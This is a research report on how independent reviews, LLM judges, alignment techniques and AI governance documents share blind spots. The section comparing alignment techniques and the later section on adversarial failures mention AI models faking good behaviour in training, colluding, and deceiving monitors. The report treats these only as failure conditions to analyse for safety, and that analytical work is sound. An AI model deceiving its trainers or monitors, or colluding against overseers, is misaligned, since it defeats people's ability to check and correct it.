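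Some mistakes appeared in both projects, even though the projects were 17 years apart, on different continents and in different programming languages. The program was supposed to cut each sensor reading down to 12 binary digits. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams left out this step. Division by zero caused trouble only in the NASA project, and Cai and colleagues suggest that programming courses now teach students to avoid it. If they are right, a profession can remove a shared mistake by changing what it teaches.

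A shared specification can lead even experienced people to make the same mistakes. Bishop describes a project in which teams in England, Norway and Finland each programmed a protection system for a nuclear reactor. When the researchers compared the finished programs, every fault they found came from omissions and ambiguities in the requirements. Five of these faults affected only one program each and two affected two programs each, so the teams often interpreted the same defective text differently. In an earlier reactor experiment, the specification accounted for only 12 of 104 faults at first, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing.

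### Separate teams searching one document

Searching a requirements document for faults is more like writing a standard than programming is. *N-Fold Inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990) proposed giving the same document to several teams and combining their lists of faults. Martin and Tsai hoped that the teams would mostly find different faults. They planted 99 faults in a 22-page description of a railway traffic control system, and teams of three final-year students searched it for six hours. *An Experimental Study of Fault Detection in User Requirements Documents* (Schneider, Martin and Tsai, 1992) repeated the exercise with nine teams.

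In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi compare the repeat with their own experiments at the Technion in Israel. They planted 18 faults in a two-page document for a costume shop's database and 17 in a three-page document for a missile launcher. The last column of the table shows what all the teams would miss, calculated as if their misses were independent and every fault were equally hard to find.

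| Document and inspectors | Teams | Found by an average team | Found by at least one team | Missed by all teams | Expected to be missed by all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, final-year students | 9 | 35% | 78% | 22% | 2% |
| Costume shop, final-year students | 7 | 39% | 83% | 17% | 3% |
| Missile launcher, final-year students | 8 | 36% | 76% | 24% | 3% |
| Costume shop, first-year students | 8 | 23% | 62% | 38% | 12% |
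| Missile launcher, first-year students | 7 | 20% | 59% | 41% | 21% |

Using several teams more than doubled the number of faults found, as Martin and Tsai had hoped. Yet in every row, the number of faults missed by every team was far higher than the calculation predicts, even though the teams often found different faults. In one costume-shop run with seven teams, no fault was found by every team and most were found by fewer than half, but all seven teams missed the same three faults.

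Kantorowitz and colleagues fitted a curve to these results. According to the curve, final-year students would miss about a fifth of the faults, and first-year students about two fifths, however many teams took part. Seven to nine teams are too few to establish this, because if each team has a 5% chance of finding a fault, seven teams would all miss it about 70% of the time. Some of the "impossible" faults may just be very hard to find.

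The planted faults included contradictions and omissions, meaning missing information or missing functions. If the numbers in the paper's chart match those in its list of faults, the three that nobody found were all omissions. That could easily be luck, as 11 of the 18 planted faults were omissions. An experiment that Kantorowitz and colleagues discarded is more suggestive, though they give no figures for it. The instructor had not told students to look for omissions, and they found only a few. Reviewers may therefore miss omissions unless they are asked to look for them.

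### Seven risk analyses of one chemical plant

The ASSURANCE project came closer to professional practice, with teams from organizations that analyze risks professionally, including a British safety regulator. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from six European countries analyzed the risks of the same ammonia storage plant, which had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes and ten smaller pressurized ones. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) describes how each team chose its own way of looking for hazards. Some started from a possible accident and worked back to its causes, some asked what would happen if each device failed, and others used checklists based on past accidents.

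*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the seven teams' accident scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that all the teams identified the most important hazardous events. They disagreed much more about how likely these events were. Their estimates for a break in the connection between a delivery truck and its unloading arm ranged from about once in 270 years to about once in seven million years. Some disagreements had mundane causes, such as one team counting 10 meters of a feed pipe where another counted 1,000.

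The teams' agreement on the main hazards is encouraging, but it cannot show that their lists were complete. No hazards had been deliberately added to the plant as a test, so we don't know what all seven teams missed. Human and managerial factors were largely outside the project's scope, and the teams shared one site visit, the same documents and some assumptions. Lauridsen and colleagues also warn against applying the finding to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and ways to prevent them.

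After comparing their first results at a workshop, the teams agreed on eleven reference scenarios for everyone to assess, all taken from one team's list. A later EU publication, the *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks*, provides common scenarios for six types of dangerous substance. A common list makes separate analyses easier to compare, but if it omits a scenario, every analysis based on it will omit that scenario too.

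### How standards committees differ from these teams

None of the teams was writing a standard. N-fold inspection most resembles the public enquiry on a draft standard, when outsiders read the same text and send comments to one committee. If the comparison holds, additional reviewers with similar training would keep finding new omissions for a while, but they would all miss many others. Asking reviewers explicitly what is missing should help. Giving them different things to look for might also help. *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) tested this idea on 48 graduate students. Kantorowitz and colleagues report that the students with specific search methods found significantly more faults than those using checklists or no set method.

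Standards committees also read one another's work, which the experimenters tried to prevent. If the nine railway teams had exchanged lists and each had adopted everything the others found, each team's share of the faults found would have risen from about 35% to 78%. But their lists would then have been identical, so all nine teams would have missed the same remaining faults. The excess of shared misses in the experiments is therefore not an estimate of the excess among AI standards.

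These experiments did not include negotiation, which can also cause omissions. The students had no reason to keep quiet about a fault they had noticed, but a committee member may give up one requirement to win agreement on another. The experiments therefore provide evidence about blind spots but little about deliberate omissions. Meetings can also suppress what individuals have noticed. *A Review of Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and Votta, 1995) lists pressure to agree with the majority, fear of raising a seemingly stupid point and domination by one person among the known problems of inspection meetings. It cites several studies in which inspectors found most defects while preparing alone.

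The reactor experiments are most relevant to standards written in response to the same request, such as those the European Commission ordered for the AI Act. If the request leaves out a hazard, every committee working from it may leave it out too. This is less of a concern with a California law and an ISO standard, because their writers had different instructions.

The experiments can't show whether a shared professional culture causes shared omissions. The programmers and inspectors were nearly all computing students or software professionals, and the ammonia teams were all specialists in industrial risk. None of the researchers gave the same document to engineers, nurses and lawyers to see whether each profession missed different things.

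## Shared errors among AI models and shared weaknesses among alignment methods

The programmers and inspectors in those experiments worked without AI, but people who analyze risks and write rules now often use language models. Engineers use them to draft hazard analyses, and researchers use them to score which risks a governance document covers. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that a presenter had told US Department of Transportation staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. The department's rules cover the safety of aircraft, freight trains and road traffic, according to Global Government Forum's *US transport department ‘to use AI to draft regulations’* (2026). If two committees that never meet ask the same model for a list of hazards, both drafts may lack any hazard the model leaves out.

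Research on AI also bears on the layered safeguards that standards often call for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that everyone recommends layers without working out how much each one helps. The usual calculation assumes that the layers fail independently.

### Models that give the same wrong answers

Using a second model from a different company would help if the two made different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this on more than 350 models. One dataset contained the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

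Models from the same developer agreed on more of their errors, by about 7 percentage points in the larger set and 2 in the smaller one. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for developer. This may be partly because the questions that good models still get wrong have one especially plausible wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike. Still, like repeated review, drafting standards with better models might leave fewer but more similar omissions.

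The same researchers also simulated employers who use language models to screen applicants for the same job, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a model picked at random from a set of 20, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable, but the result shows that 20 separate decisions can add little to a single one when the models rank people similarly.

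### How many independent judges a panel is worth

Developers often use several language models as "judges" that vote on whether an answer is right or which of two answers is better. Statisticians can convert the correlation between the judges' errors into an effective number of independent judges. Suppose that n judges all have the same error variance, σ², and that the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ. The variance of their average error is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

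m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people who had labelled the same pair. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the effective number was

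9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

At a correlation of 0.391, adding similar judges could never raise the panel's effective number of independent judges above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. A majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

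Kohli calculated that shared difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between 94% and 72%, but difficulty as defined in the Eckhardt-Lee model could still account for much of the correlation. Kohli measured difficulty by how much people disagreed about a pair, whereas the Eckhardt-Lee model would use the difficulty for the AI models. Some pairs may be easy for people and hard for every AI model.

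People did better on this measure. Ten labellers drawn at random would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent judges, depending on the dataset. A committee from a single profession would not be a random draw, so it might do worse.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, used ten judges, which were really five small open models with two different prompts each. The judges chose the better of two answers to a question, and the main estimate came from 1,133 such choices. The average correlation was 0.206, which gives

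10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) = 10 / 2.854 = 3.50

These ten judges were more independent than Kohli's nine, but they were right only about 63% of the time. Hossain and colleagues also tested a panel of one GPT, one Claude and one Grok model, from three companies. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the choices, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

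The effective number of independent votes does not measure a panel's quality. Adding other models to the three strong ones raised the effective number to 3.8 but lowered the majority's accuracy from 93.3% to 91.5%. On a safety dataset, where the three strong models had less of an advantage, the larger panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports that 21 judge configurations were worth only about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel outperformed each of its members.

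The number also depends on what counts as an error. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found that 32 judges were worth about two votes when there was one correct label, but between 2.3 and 3.8 when the aim was to reproduce how people's opinions were divided. These figures therefore can't show that, say, nine AI standards are worth 2.2 independent ones. Estimating that number would require measuring the correlation between the standards' omissions.

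### An average correlation can hide what everyone misses

Even perfectly measured correlations between each pair of standards would not show how many hazards are missing from every standard. The table gives an invented example with three standards, A, B and C, and 100 hazards divided into four groups of 25.

| Hazards | Omitted in case 1 by | Omitted in case 2 by |
|---|---|---|
| 1–25 | None | A, B and C |
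| 26–50 | A and B | A only |
| 51–75 | A and C | B only |
| 76–100 | B and C | C only |

In both cases, each standard omits 50 hazards and each pair of standards shares 25 omissions, the number expected by chance, so every pairwise correlation is zero. But in case 1 every hazard appears in at least one standard, while in case 2 all three standards omit the same 25 hazards.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general point for language models and measures how much it matters. Chen gave 67 models the same 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%, although a standard statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems (95% interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A coverage study should likewise report how many risks no document covers, as well as the average overlap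 between pairs. This count is easy to get from the same data.

### Choosing models that fail differently

Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the joint rate is

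p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Pairing models from different families instead of the same family cut the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows why the gain is so small. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8% of them, and reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but reducing each model's error rate to 15% lowers it to 6.8%. For a standards body choosing a second reviewer, competence may matter more than a different background, unless the difference in background is large.

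Choosing models that construct their answers differently works somewhat better. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured this difference among 38 models by testing how well pairs of responses compress together. In majority votes, panels of five models chosen for this difference gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than equally capable panels. Differences in the answers' meaning did not predict fewer shared errors when the researchers controlled for the compression measure.

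Li and colleagues found that replacing at most two members of a small panel could make it more accurate and more diverse. The models they removed were among the six most accurate individually, but their errors largely duplicated those of other members. A standards body could similarly choose reviewers who have caught problems that others missed, if it has records of this.

### AI assistance in safety analysis

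Most of these experiments used questions with known answers. The evidence is weaker for listing the hazards of a new technology, which is a more open-ended task. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) says that language models asked for AI risks often list generic concerns such as privacy and bias and overlook subtler harms. If several committees relied on such lists, they would all tend to miss the subtler harms.

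There is some dispute about how alike the models' open-ended answers are. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) criticize an influential claim that models converge on the same ideas. They show that much of the measured similarity comes from the answers responding to the same question. Some similarity remains after they account for this, but changing the prompt reliably made answers more diverse.

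Risk estimates may also be too uniform. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), language models playing experts gave probabilities within 6% of human experts' estimates on average, but the models' estimates varied less than the humans' did. That could be genuine agreement, or it could mean that giving one model several expert roles doesn't produce several opinions.

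*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that an AI draft can also lead a human reviewer to find fewer hazards. An engineer who starts from the draft may think only in its categories, spend most of the time checking its entries, and doubt any hazard the AI did not list. Managers may then cut the time for the analysis because the draft took only minutes.

Siddique turns this into a formula. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85% of hazards and the AI finds 65%. The engineer's ability to find the remaining hazards is multiplied by 0.8 for the effect of the draft's categories, 0.3 for checking, 0.7 for self-doubt and 0.6 for haste, which leaves about a tenth of its normal level. The engineer therefore finds only 8.6% of what the AI missed, and together they find 68% of hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone.

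Siddique calls these percentages illustrative and asks for controlled studies to measure them. None of them comes from observing safety engineers, so the result shows only that AI help could make an analysis worse.

Siddique recommends having people and the AI work separately before combining their lists, and calculates that this would find 88% of hazards. Comparing this with the 68% is unfair because the 88% assumes three human analysts instead of one. With one analyst, Siddique's formula for separate work gives 84%, slightly worse than the engineer alone. The formula assumes that shared blind spots hide 12% of hazards from everybody, while the figure for the lone engineer leaves this out. The 12% is also invented, but it has the right consequence that adding analysts with the same blind spots can never raise the total above 88%.

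The data in Siddique's paper come from other researchers. In one study, 64% of a language model's responses about hazards contained useful information. In another, which tested four models on a common method for analyzing industrial plants, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios made sense. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 identified. These studies appeared between 2023 and 2025, and newer models may well do better. A field experiment with 758 consultants is more relevant to the theory. AI assistance reduced their performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities, though the tasks were not safety analyses.

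These studies mostly measure whether the AI's output is useful or correct. To find out whether a shared tool causes shared omissions, researchers would need several teams to analyze the same system, some with the same model, some with different models and some with no model. They could then compare what each group left out.

To tell whether two existing standards got the same gap from the same model, investigators would need a log of which model the drafters used and when. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) notes that AI-assisted hazard analysis examines the target system but not the AI tool, and lists unlogged model calls among the tool's hazards.

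### Alignment techniques with the same weaknesses

A standard that calls for several safeguards can also fail if the available safeguards have the same weaknesses. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines this problem for alignment techniques, which are methods of ensuring that AI systems do not cause harm. The paper starts with an example of ten safeguards that each fail with probability 0.1. If they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If they always fail at the same time, that probability is 0.1, the same as for a single safeguard.

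Weaker dependence can also make the calculation badly wrong. If a condition that defeats all ten layers occurs 1% of the time, the probability of total failure is at least 1%. That is 100 million times the probability if the layers failed independently, even though each layer usually fails for its own reasons.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- **Human feedback** trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
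- **AI feedback** replaces some or all of those ratings with another model's, based on written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong training** uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.
- **Debate** has two AI systems argue before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering** changes the internal activity that goes with concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI** is a proposed system that explains and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
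- **Iterated amplification** has a person split a task among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the combined result.

They asked whether each technique could fail under seven conditions. Developers might be unwilling to pay for it, or AI capabilities might become extreme or jump suddenly. A model might learn early in training to fake good behavior, or several models might collude. Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, might make a model misbehave much more widely, which is called "emergent misalignment." Checking an answer might be about as hard as producing it, and good behavior in training might not carry over to new situations. In the table, "yes" means the condition could defeat the technique.

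| Technique | High cost | Capability jumps | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard to check | Bad carry-over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI feedback | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weak-to-strong | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Debate | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representation engineering | No | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
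| Scientist AI | Yes | Unclear | No | Unclear | No | No | No |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Dung and Mai divide the techniques into three groups. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training require few resources and share nearly all their weaknesses, partly because they all build on standard language model training. Scientist AI and iterated amplification require many more resources but avoid most of those weaknesses. Debate and representation engineering fall in between on resources and complement each other, since debate can expose early deception and representation engineering handles most of what debate does not. Both could still fail if their training generalizes poorly.

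The paper describes its analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain" and its choice of conditions as incomplete. Its explanations also contradict three entries in the table. According to the text, capability jumps could defeat Scientist AI, and iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion. If the text is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of the two in the table, and looks much less promising.

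The overlap between human feedback and AI feedback is also less surprising than it looks. Human feedback has five of the seven weaknesses and AI feedback has six, so they would share about 4.3 by chance, and they actually share five. Most of the overlap arises because each technique has so many weaknesses, as with the two thin instruments at the beginning of this report. A "yes" in the table means only a non-negligible chance of failure, so nobody can calculate a joint failure rate from it.

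Dung and Mai also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls. A standard that combines training with monitoring and an emergency shutdown might therefore have more independent layers than their table suggests. Anyone writing such a standard would still need to check that the layers are independent, because a model that deceives its trainers might deceive a monitor too.

### Failures that an adversary causes

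Correlations measured in advance may be a poor guide to how protections will fail against an intelligent adversary, who can look for ways to make them fail together even if they never did so in testing. This is a serious objection for AI safety, where the adversary could be a hacker or the AI system itself.

In an experiment that illustrates the problem, Hossain and colleagues altered the answer key so that the errors were concentrated where judges biased by the order of the answers had voted the wrong way. The majority's verdicts became less reliable, but the measured correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.07 and the effective number of judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0, which would have suggested that the panel had improved.

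Dung and Mai's analysis partly answers the objection because its seven conditions already include deception and collusion, two ways for AI systems to work against their overseers. Known shared weaknesses also still matter against an adversary, who can exploit them without discovering anything new. A high correlation is therefore a good reason to distrust a set of layers, but a low one is only weak evidence that they will work. A standard could call for developers to have skilled attackers test all the layers together, which would reveal some joint failures that testing each layer separately would miss.

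## Which risks laws, standards and guidelines leave out

Researchers have scored about a thousand documents from standards committees, legislatures and agencies against a list of AI risks. Most of the documents cover few of the risks, and some risks are missing from nearly all of them. The largest companies also say little about many of the same risks. Most of this evidence comes from one research team using one list, so the findings are not fully independent of one another.

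### How a coverage study works

In a coverage study, researchers fill in a grid with a row for each risk and a column for each document. They choose the documents and what to measure them against, score every cell, and check whether other scorers would give the same scores.

The apparent gaps depend heavily on which documents are studied and how they are scored. A collection of company policies on advanced models will probably look strong on bioweapons and weak on jobs, while a collection of labor laws would show the reverse. Some studies record only whether a document mentions a risk, while others give more credit for a detailed requirement.

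Two people can each score every document when there are only a few, then compare their answers. For a thousand documents, researchers usually have a language model do the scoring and compare its scores with people's on a small sample. If the model fails to recognize a risk in unfamiliar wording, it may mark that risk as missing from every document, which will look like a shared omission. If it too readily counts risks as covered, it will hide real omissions.

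### The MIT AI Risk Repository

Most of the studies below use a yardstick from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024). It takes AI risks from published lists, called frameworks, and sorts them into types. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, grouped into 24 types in seven areas.

| Area | Types of risk |
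|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination; toxic content; unequal performance across groups |
| Privacy and security | Loss of privacy; security weaknesses in AI systems |
| Misinformation | False information; loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and surveillance; cyberattacks and weapons; fraud and scams |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance on AI; loss of human agency |
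| Society and environment | Power centralization; inequality and worse jobs; devaluation of human work; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
| AI system safety | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Competitive dynamics are races between developers or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. Misalignment means that an AI system acts against human goals or values. Multi-agent risks arise when AI systems interact, for example by colluding or by setting off a chain of failures. AI welfare concerns the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient.

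The first edition, in 2024, drew on 43 frameworks and had 23 types of risk. The average framework covered 34% of the types and the most thorough covered 70%, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). Slattery worried at the time that decision-makers who relied on incomplete overviews would develop "collective blind spots". The 2026 edition draws on 31 more frameworks, but the average one still covers only 8 of the 24 types (33%), and the most thorough covers 20 (83%).

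Of the 74 frameworks, 59 are academic papers or preprints and 15 are reports, so their gaps are mostly gaps in the research literature. Finding out what laws and standards leave out required applying the list to them directly.

### A thousand documents in the AGORA archive

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University maintains AGORA, an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 950 AGORA documents against the MIT list. In April 2026, CSET announced an update that covers more than 1,000 documents (*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026).

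According to CSET, the team chose a scorer by comparing five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, so it scored the whole archive. Six documents is a small test for a job of this size. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says in its description of the 2026 data that it relies on spot-checks while a systematic validation study continues.

The risks that appear in the most documents are security weaknesses, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Those that appear in the fewest are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, devaluation of human work, power centralization and environmental harm.

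The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the archive consists mostly of English-language US government documents, the majority of them federal, so the results do not represent AI rules worldwide. It also found that the model tends to overstate coverage when a document contains governance language. This may help explain why governance failure ranks so high. A document that sets up an oversight board should not count as covering the risk that oversight will fail, but the model could easily count it. The same bias makes the gaps more believable, since they appeared even though the model tends to overstate coverage.

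### US federal documents

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examines 684 federal documents from the archive that had major activity between January 2020 and 20 January 2026, including bills that Congress never passed. The scale has three levels: no mention, a brief mention without specific measures, and a clear description of measures, usually at least a paragraph long.

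Their counts imply that the average document mentions 3.8 of the 24 risks and describes measures for only 1.2. Together, the documents mention every risk except AI welfare, but this coverage depends on a few documents. Only one document describes measures against power centralization, one against multi-agent risks, two against environmental harm, and none against the devaluation of human work.

The same counts can show whether the omissions are correlated. If every risk had the same chance of a mention, each would appear in roughly 90 to 130 documents. Only four of the 24 risks fall in that range, and the counts run from zero for AI welfare to 332 for security weaknesses. In terms of the Eckhardt-Lee model, some risks are much more "difficult" than others. The table gives the number of risks that would be missing from every document in a random selection.

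| Documents picked at random | Expected if every risk were equally likely to be left out | Expected from the actual counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.9 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 8.3 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3.6 |

The correlation hardly matters for two documents, because each leaves out about 20 of the 24 risks and chance alone would produce nearly all of their shared omissions, as in the earlier example of two invented instruments that each cover few risks. It matters a great deal for 30 documents. If omissions were random, 30 short documents would almost certainly cover all 24 risks between them, but because omissions are correlated, three or four risks would usually still be missing.

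Hung and colleagues also recorded which of 14 sectors each document mentions. They compared the results with a survey in which 272 experts rated how vulnerable each sector is to each risk. National security appears in 61% of the documents and public administration in 57%, but health care in only 25% and finance in 14%. The experts' median rating for finance was "extremely vulnerable" on 17 of the 24 risks.

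Banks and hospitals already have to obey many laws that apply to AI without being about it, but AGORA generally excludes such laws. Hung and colleagues acknowledge this, though they doubt that general rules deal fully with problems such as opaque decisions by AI systems. Governments also naturally write a lot about their own agencies, over which they have the clearest authority.

### Twenty-one prominent instruments

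In a large archive, a minor bill counts as much as the EU's AI Act. In the forum post *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, Franklin (2026) instead scored 21 instruments chosen for their prominence, geographic diversity and relevance to the most advanced AI. They include the AI Act, NIST's risk management framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments signed at the first AI Safety Summit in 2023.

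Franklin used a different measure, scoring each instrument from 0 to 3 on 29 risks in eight categories. A 0 means the instrument does not address the risk, and a 1 means it acknowledges the risk but does nothing about it. A 2 means it contains specific requirements or recommended practices, and a 3 means audits, penalties or other enforcement back them up.

The average score across all 609 cells is 0.64. Alignment and control has the highest category average, at 1.04, partly because company safety frameworks score well on technical risks. Economic and systemic risks have the lowest, at 0.30. In the federal documents, by contrast, misalignment is one of the less common risks, and only 6% mention it. The difference is probably because Franklin picked instruments relevant to advanced AI.

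Eleven of the 29 risks have scores near zero across all 21 instruments. To judge whether this could happen by chance, suppose that a share q of the cells were blank and that the blanks fell at random. A given row would be blank in all 21 instruments with probability q²¹, so the expected number of completely blank rows would be

29 × q²¹

If 70% of the cells were blank, this would be about 0.02. In other words, even a single blank row would be surprising.

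Franklin's post does not give the share of blank cells at this level of detail. It gives 58% for the eight broad categories, but a category can contain both blank and filled cells. The average score of 0.64 still limits what the share could be. If every filled cell scored 1, 64% of cells would be filled and 36% blank. If every filled cell scored 3, 21% would be filled and 79% blank. Even at 79%, the expected number of completely blank rows is about 0.2, and it would be lower if some instruments were more thorough than others.

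But Franklin does not define "near zero", which could include rows that aren't entirely blank. For example, if two instruments acknowledge a risk and the other 19 ignore it, the row's average is about 0.1. If the term covers rows with at most two filled cells, we would expect about 0.8 such rows by chance when 70% of the cells are blank, and about 4.2 when 79% are. Eleven is well above both figures, so the omissions seem to be correlated.

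There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Franklin appears to have done the scoring alone, although anyone can check the published scores and supporting excerpts. Several of the eleven rows, such as "macroprudential AI regulation" and "deceptive alignment monitoring", are safeguards rather than risks, so an instrument could address the underlying danger in another way and still get a zero. Crisis coordination is among the eleven, but according to a later part of the post, it does not fit cleanly into any of the 29 rows.

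### What the largest companies acknowledge

Many instruments leave it to companies to identify their own risks, as the management system standard ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's Code of Practice both do to some extent. If companies overlook the same risks as the people who write the rules, neither group will correct the other's omissions.

*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 companies for statements acknowledging any of the 24 MIT risks. The companies were the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random 100 from the next 900, and the documents included an annual report from each. A language model suggested the classifications and people reviewed every one, which is a much stronger check than the AGORA mapping had.

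Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risks, and the average company acknowledged 2.9. The table compares these companies with the federal documents on some of the risks.

| Risk | Federal documents that mention it | Largest 100 companies that acknowledge it |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 49% | 15% |
| Governance failure | 39% | 7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 0% |
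| Loss of privacy | 27% | 26% |
| Unfair discrimination | 13% | 41% |
| Environmental harm | 6% | 16% |
| Misalignment | 6% | 2% |
| Loss of a shared sense of reality | 6% | 0% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 5% | 3% |
| Power centralization | 3% | 0% |
| Devaluation of human work | 2% | 25% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 1% |
| AI welfare | 0% | 0% |

Ten of the 24 risks appear in fewer than a tenth of the federal documents. For 13 of the 24, fewer than a tenth of the companies acknowledge the risk. If the two sets were unrelated, they would share about 5.4 risks on average. They share eight: six that are in the table, plus toxic content and loss of human agency. An overlap at least that large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is moderate evidence that governments and companies neglect the same risks, though the cutoff of a tenth is arbitrary.

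Companies and federal documents also leave out different risks. No company in the top 100 acknowledged competitive dynamics, which more than a third of the federal documents mention, though some of those documents may be about beating China and have been scored generously. Companies have an obvious reason not to tell shareholders that they may be racing ahead at the expense of safety. A quarter of the companies acknowledged the devaluation of human work, which federal documents almost never mention. Companies were most likely to acknowledge it in the sectors that experts consider extremely vulnerable to it, where it could threaten their own business.

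Saeri and colleagues suggest that companies report risks to their own finances and neglect risks whose harms fall on other people. If so, companies and governments omit risks for partly different reasons, and each covers some of what the other leaves out.

The study calls power centralization, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities "blind spots" because experts rated them among the most severe risks and almost none of the largest companies acknowledged them. This does not prove that the companies overlooked these risks, since a company's lawyers may know about a risk and prefer to leave it out of the annual report. Among the 13 general-purpose AI developers in the top 100, 11 acknowledged discrimination but only two acknowledged misalignment, although the rest had very likely heard of it. The sample includes only listed companies, so it leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic.

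### One team and one list

The repository, the AGORA mapping, the federal study and the company study all rely on the MIT list, and Slattery, Saeri and Neil Thompson co-wrote all four. The 272 experts rated the same 24 risks. The team also uses the list to classify reports of harm caused by AI, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). A common list makes the results easy to compare, but any mistake in it affects all of them.

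The federal study also uses documents and scores from the AGORA mapping, so it cannot confirm that mapping's results. The company study is more independent because it uses different documents and more human review. Of these comparisons, only Franklin's matrix uses both a different list and a different scorer.

The MIT list can contain only risks that someone has already published in English in a suitable framework. The 2024 edition had no separate entry for multi-agent risks, so scoring laws against it that year could not have shown that nearly all of them ignored the subject. Multi-agent risks are now one of the clearest omissions in the results. Other risks are probably missing from the list today, and capture-recapture estimates cannot reveal them.

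The list's sources place 62% of the risks after an AI system's release and only 13% before it. Slattery and colleagues say they cannot tell whether this balance is right, but that too much attention to released systems could hide dangers from development.

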